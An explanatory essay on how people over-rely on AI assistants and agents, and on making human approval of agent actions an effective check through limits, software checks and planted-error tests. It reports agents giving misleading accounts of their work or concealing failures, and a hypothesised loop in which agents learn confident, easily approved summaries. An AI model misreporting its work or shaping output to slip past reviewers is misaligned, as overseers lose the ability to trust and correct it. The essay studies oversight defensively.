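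There is less evidence that a human-like manner increases reliance. Freire and colleagues list features that designers add to make a system seem human, including names, voices, emotional language and references to itself as "I". Their article is a review, so it suggests a plausible cause but doesn't measure the effect. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups the same answers with the same planted errors, written in a warm, personal style for one group and a plain style for the other. Employers can remove compliments and expressions of feeling from a work tool without waiting for the result, since few people need them to do their jobs.

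Having the assistant ask for users' views before it answers can help them stay in control of a decision, but it can have the opposite effect if the assistant tends to flatter. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to give a struggling employee another chance. If the assistant asks what she thinks and she says she is leaning towards dismissal, it may simply supply reasons for dismissal. She would do better to write down her view where the assistant can't see it, ask for the best case for each option, and then see whether anything in the reply changes her mind.

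### What the companies have written

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company's AI assistant should behave. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, unless they have said that they want to improve. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery and to favour "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". The document says that people can healthily depend on an AI as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. It also warns against paternalism and moralising, and says that unhelpful answers have real drawbacks.

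This standard is sensible but hard to apply within one conversation, because the trainee bookkeeper's question about the invoice looks exactly like the shop owner's. Unless the trainee says she is learning, the assistant has to guess. She can tell it in one sentence, such as "I'm learning this, so don't give me the answer until I've tried."

In the February 2025 version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and allows it to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that this version ran to 63 pages and made customisation one of its three main principles. Within three months of publishing it, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. A company's written rules are therefore good evidence of its intentions but only weak evidence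 of how its assistant currently behaves.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the company's rules gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". An employer can test an assistant by giving it ten plans with an obvious flaw, each introduced with "I'm really proud of this", and counting how often it mentions the flaw. The employer should repeat the test after every update.

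### Can users get around it?

In 2025, the main assistants also added modes for people who want to learn: ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. The assistant leads the user through a problem with questions and smaller steps instead of answering at once. But users have to choose the mode, and in ChatGPT they could switch it off in the middle of a conversation. These modes therefore depend on users' self-restraint, and someone in a hurry can skip them.

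The Turkish experiment isn't evidence that they work. Pupils there couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot or open another one, because their laptops opened directly on the assigned tool and a teacher and an IT assistant watched the room for other websites. The tutor's prompt also told it to ignore requests to play a role or override its instructions, which are common ways to get an answer from a chatbot. The exam results therefore reflect the effects of both the tutor and the supervision.

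| Setting | Who can change it | What a hurried user is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode | The user | Switch it off |
| Hints written into a school's or firm's own assistant | The administrator | Open another chatbot |
| The same hints, in a supervised room with no other chatbot | The administrator | Try to coax out the answer, or give up |
| Less flattery and more honest doubt, through training | The AI company | Usually nothing |

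A hint takes up the user's time, so she has most reason to escape it when she is tired or busy. The setting in the last row, such as leaving out a compliment or adding "I'm not sure", takes almost no time or effort from her, so it can go on protecting her when she isn't trying to protect herself. It meets the test for structural protection better than hints do, although it doesn't force her to think. Its weaknesses are that some people will prefer a more agreeable rival, as the ratings of Claude suggest, and that the company can change the assistant's behaviour overnight.

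Hints need other measures to keep them in use. A school can combine them with supervised practice and exams without AI, which give pupils a reason to want the hint. A firm can combine them with a workflow that requires employees to give their own answer before the AI gives its answer.

### The case against withholding answers

If an adult with a tax return due tonight asks a question and knows what she wants, an assistant that replies with another question treats her as a pupil, without knowing what else she has to do this evening. She may have reasonably decided that she will never need to understand depreciation. The learning benefits are also modest so far. In Turkey, pupils spent 13% longer with the tutor than others did with the chatbot, but in the exam they only matched classmates who had used books and notes.

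Withholding answers may also protect nobody, because people can switch to another assistant. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which refusals frustrated users. Those studies mostly concerned refusals for safety reasons, but a hint can feel like a refusal to someone in a hurry. If one company's assistant gives hints and its rival's gives answers, the people most tempted to surrender their thinking will probably switch first. The company then loses those customers, and they are less protected than if it had given them the answer along with the working.

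This is a convincing argument against making hints the default for adults. It is weaker when the user has asked to learn, or when a school or employer must make sure she can do the work without help. Guided help also doesn't always discourage use. Pupils in Turkey who had the tutor sent it more messages than other pupils sent the chatbot, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers, though they had no other AI to use. The argument has little force against having the assistant admit doubt or flatter less, since neither withholds anything from the user.

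An accounting firm could set its assistant to give everyone answers with the working shown by default. When the assistant can't answer a question, it would indicate this and name a colleague to ask. Trainees would get hints instead of answers, but only on the few topics they are currently learning. A button marked "I need the answer now" would override the hint, so that no client has to wait because of someone's training.

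The firm should count how often trainees press the button. If a trainee presses it on most sales-tax questions, her supervisor can spend half an hour teaching her the method. Once she passes a short sales-tax test without AI, the assistant goes back to giving her full answers on that topic.

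## Making human approval of AI agents a real check

Unlike an assistant that only answers questions, an AI agent acts by itself, often taking dozens of steps in a row. By the time anyone notices a mistake, the agent may already have deleted a file or paid the wrong account. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve the agent's actions or be able to stop them. In this role, cognitive surrender means approving actions without examining them.

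Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle returns. For each return, the agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, issues a refund, updates the stock list and replies. If it asks the manager for permission 12 times per return, and the shop gets 50 returns a day, she has to answer 600 requests a day. At ten seconds each, that takes 100 minutes, and ten seconds isn't long enough to look up an order.

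### Why agents are harder to supervise

Many people read permission requests less closely as they get more of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" cancelled out the time an agent was supposed to save. Because these are self-reports, people probably read the requests less carefully than they said.

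An approval request may not give even a careful user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because it would otherwise have prompted them hundreds of times per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script authorises everything in it. Because the study looked only at reports of damage, it can't show how often approval prevents it.

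Sometimes the danger lies in a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The furniture shop's agent might ask to save a list of customers' addresses in a folder, which is harmless. An hour later it might ask to share the folder with a supplier, which also looks harmless but would give the supplier the addresses.

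To spot this, the manager would have to follow the agent's whole record. According to Mitchell and colleagues, that record includes the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other agents, and it grows faster than anyone can read. Agents also sometimes give misleading accounts of their work or conceal failures. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

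The manager is also the agent's customer, so she wants the returns finished, but as its supervisor she has to delay them.

### Does supervising wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to supervision itself, arguing that approving an agent's work wears down the skill and alertness needed to catch its mistakes. They also describe a feedback loop that could make the agents worse.

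1. A tired supervisor approves a plan because its summary sounds confident.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train or evaluate the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Its next supervisor finds it even easier to approve without thinking.

The first step has the best evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also knew they were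 in a test environment, so they had less to lose than they would at work.

The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues infer it mostly from other uses of AI, including the Polish colonoscopy study and the brain recordings of essay writers, both of which have serious limits. The rest of the feedback loop is conjecture, and they call it "potential". Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to some conversations that could harm them, so approval can be a poor guide to quality. But this doesn't show that approvals from tired users have made any agent easier to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

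They answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people may adapt by becoming less careful, although that can be reasonable with an agent that has proved reliable.

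Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people need attention and expertise to use an explanation, and that no interface can relieve a reviewer's fatigue.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that an AI trained on human ratings will inherit the raters' lapses. This reply leaves out a more practical possibility, which is that imperfect software could replace a human check if it performs better than the human, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

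### Fewer requests, and better ones

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view first, choose whether to see the AI's, or say what evidence would change their minds |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do unasked, related changes in one batch, software checks |
| Monitoring | Records of review time and overrides, planted errors, audits of past decisions |
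| Training | Practice without AI, lessons on typical errors, learning to notice one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Roles | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approving, no targets for volume |

Nobody has tested these measures together. A team should probably start with the ones that reduce the number of requests, because a reviewer with 600 requests has no time for the other measures.

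The first step is to limit what the agent may do without asking. These limits work only if they determine in advance whether an action is allowed, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action, and another saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

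| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Approved actions flagged by a model | 10 | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

People who set rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rare "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this. Some people in the third group joined later and weren't randomly assigned, which makes the comparison less reliable.

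The furniture shop should therefore use "ask" sparingly. Its agent may read orders, draft emails and refund up to $100 to the card the customer paid with. It may never delete an order or change a customer's saved payment details.

The next step is to require approval only for consequential actions, which at the shop means refunds above $100 or to a different card. That leaves about 20 requests a day. Spending two minutes on each, enough time to look at the order, takes 40 minutes instead of 100.

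Asking for approval less often means that some bad actions never reach a person, but it can still be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets 300 and has stopped reading by the time the malicious one arrives. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, if a fresh reviewer blocks 17% of dangerous actions and a tired one blocks 5%, a filter that keeps the reviewer fresh leads to more being blocked as long as it passes on more than about 29% of them (5 ÷ 17). Yan's participants did no better with 10 requests than with 18, but 18 is probably too few to tire anyone.

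Related steps should go on one page. For each large refund, the reviewer sees the customer's email, the order, the amount, the destination card and the change to the stock list. The page has to stay short enough to review properly. Osmani describes scanning a 600-line change to a program, seeing that the tests passed and approving it. He concludes that he had "ratified" the code without reviewing it.

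People may also think harder about a whole plan than about a single step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, though, so the difference doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully. An agent may depart from its plan, so the shop's software should require a new approval if the refund differs in any way from the one that was approved.

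### Letting software do the checking

Software can check that the order exists, that the refund isn't larger than the price and that the shop hasn't already paid it. These checks don't take judgement, and a person doing them repeatedly could get bored.

AI models can now make less clear-cut checks too. Anthropic ran the commands from its experiment through "auto mode", in which a separate AI check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. The check blocked 89% of the commands.

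| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone would have blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and having the testers review everything as well would have raised that to 943. This is the best evidence for the view that routine human approval adds almost nothing. But it comes from Anthropic's explanation of a change to its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which suits an automated check. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

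People can still approve an action that the software flags but doesn't block. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people approved 46% of them. The furniture shop's software should therefore reject duplicate refunds and leave people the cases that depend on information the software doesn't have, such as a promise the manager made to a customer by phone.

### Who reviews, and for how long

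The manager is a poor choice of reviewer if the owner judges her by how many returns she clears. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a reviewer who does not gain from approving the agent's work. The shop's bookkeeper might do it instead, since he knows what a normal refund looks like and nobody measures him on speed. If the business is too small to have a separate reviewer, the owner can at least stop judging the manager by the number of returns she clears.

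The bookkeeper also needs breaks. At the European airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), X-ray baggage screeners usually move to another position after about 20 minutes. The bookkeeper could likewise review ten refunds in the morning and ten in the afternoon. There is no good evidence yet on how long people can review an agent's work before they stop paying attention, so the shop will have to run its own tests.

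With only 20 requests a day, he also has time to write down what he would refund before he sees the agent's figure. He can also handle a few returns each month without the agent to keep in practice.

### Testing whether the reviewer catches errors

The approval software can record how long each review takes and how often the bookkeeper overrides the agent. Suppose he spent 110 seconds on each refund in March and rejected 6% of them, but in September he spends 35 seconds and rejects 1%. He may have stopped checking, but he may also have become quicker, or the agent may have improved. It is more worrying if he spends as long on a refund for one chair as on a disputed order of nine items, or if he no longer asks for more information when the sums are large. The records can suggest where to look for missed errors, but they can't show whether he missed any.

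Planted errors can make human approval of AI agents a real check. Airports have used them for years in a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether she caught it. The planted images measure her performance and also give her something to find, which matters because people tend to overlook things they rarely see, and most screeners almost never see a real bomb.

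Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to smuggle past them. But they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a score on planted errors probably overstates how well a person catches real ones.

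One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six did. In some, a threat such as a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, which makes it easier to spot. The effect was small overall. They estimate that without these badly aligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%.

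The furniture shop can take its planted errors from mistakes the agent has made, such as a refund for a sofa that was never returned. It should choose mistakes that the software checks missed, since the bookkeeper has to catch those. The software shows the false request on his page but never pays it, whatever he decides. It should plant the errors at random times, because if he expects exactly one a day, he may relax once he has found it.

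Suppose he catches 8 of the first 20 errors, or 40%. His long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which is the usual 95% range. If it were 64%, he would still catch 8 or fewer out of 20 about one time in 40, and if it were 19%, he would catch 8 or more just as rarely.

| Planted errors caught | Share caught | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
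| 40 of 100 | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| 160 of 400 | 40% | 35% to 45% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

The shop can use the range to judge whether the check is worth its cost. Suppose 50 wrong refunds a year reach the bookkeeper, averaging $300 each, for a total of $15,000. His 40 minutes a day cost the shop about $4,200 a year, so the check pays for itself if he catches more than 28% of them. If he caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the shop can't tell whether he does, but if he caught 40 of 100, it can be fairly confident, provided that real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones.

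Asking for approval less often leaves less room to test reviewers with planted errors. At one planted error a day, a reviewer needs 100 working days to complete 100 tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per person were enough for a first indication of how well individual screeners performed, when the images were hard enough. They recommended a stricter standard, which took 214 tests on average, if the results had consequences such as compulsory retraining. Pooling results from several reviewers provides enough data to judge the procedure, but not each person.

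When a shop plants errors among an AI agent's refund requests to test the person who approves them, it also has to count the genuine requests he rejects. If he rejects 40% of the planted errors and 38% of the genuine requests, he is doing little better than guessing.

### Surveillance and gaming

A system that records every pause can make a reviewer's job unpleasant, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that data collected to support reviewers could end up in their performance evaluations. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the owner demands at least 90 seconds per refund, the bookkeeper can leave the page open without reading it, and if she demands more overrides, he can reject a few refunds at random.

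Planted errors are harder to game, but people can learn to recognise them. At the airport, scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at their jobs or more familiar with the images. The airport also ran undercover tests. One reason to run them is that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat.

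The shop could tell its staff that it plants errors, replace them regularly, delete individual timings after a month and keep the results out of appraisals. It would lose some control, because a reviewer who never checks anything would face no penalty. At airports, by contrast, EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Personal consequences are easier to justify at an airport, where a missed error could bring down a plane, than at a shop, where it costs $300.

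If the bookkeeper's rate stays low, the shop should first change the job, for example by showing him clearer pages or fewer requests. It then needs another round of tests to see whether the change helped. An improvement from 40 to 55 out of 100 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. If nothing helps, the shop can stop the agent from making large refunds, or openly accept the losses and save the bookkeeper's time.

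### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight of AI. The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as one. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

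In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of duties between providers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it, doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider of a hiring tool can warn recruiters about automation bias, but it can't stop an employer from giving each of them 400 applications a day.

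Awareness is also a weak protection, since flawed recommendations misled the doctors in Pakistan even after their AI training. But Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that they can, such as results from tests with planted errors.

The article has a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each catches 40% of errors and they work independently, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors or if each relies on the other to check.

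None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations therefore have time to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

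### Who takes the blame

A requirement for human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies require. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter also says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

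Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. These requirements would be excessive for a furniture shop, but they are reasonable for a government that wants an algorithm to help decide who gets benefits or bail. Even a weak check catches some errors, which is the main argument against Green. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but it doesn't justify treating the reviewer's presence as evidence that the system is safe.

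When a weak check fails, the reviewer may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors and said less about the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand. A reverse centaur who must approve documents faster than anyone could read them is in the same position.

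Test results can make it harder to shift the blame in this way. Suppose the bookkeeper misses a $2,000 refund to a fraudster. If the shop has never tested the check, the owner can say he should have been more careful. It is harder for her to say that if she has known for months that he catches about 40% of errors and has kept the procedure anyway, because she has chosen to let the other 60% through.
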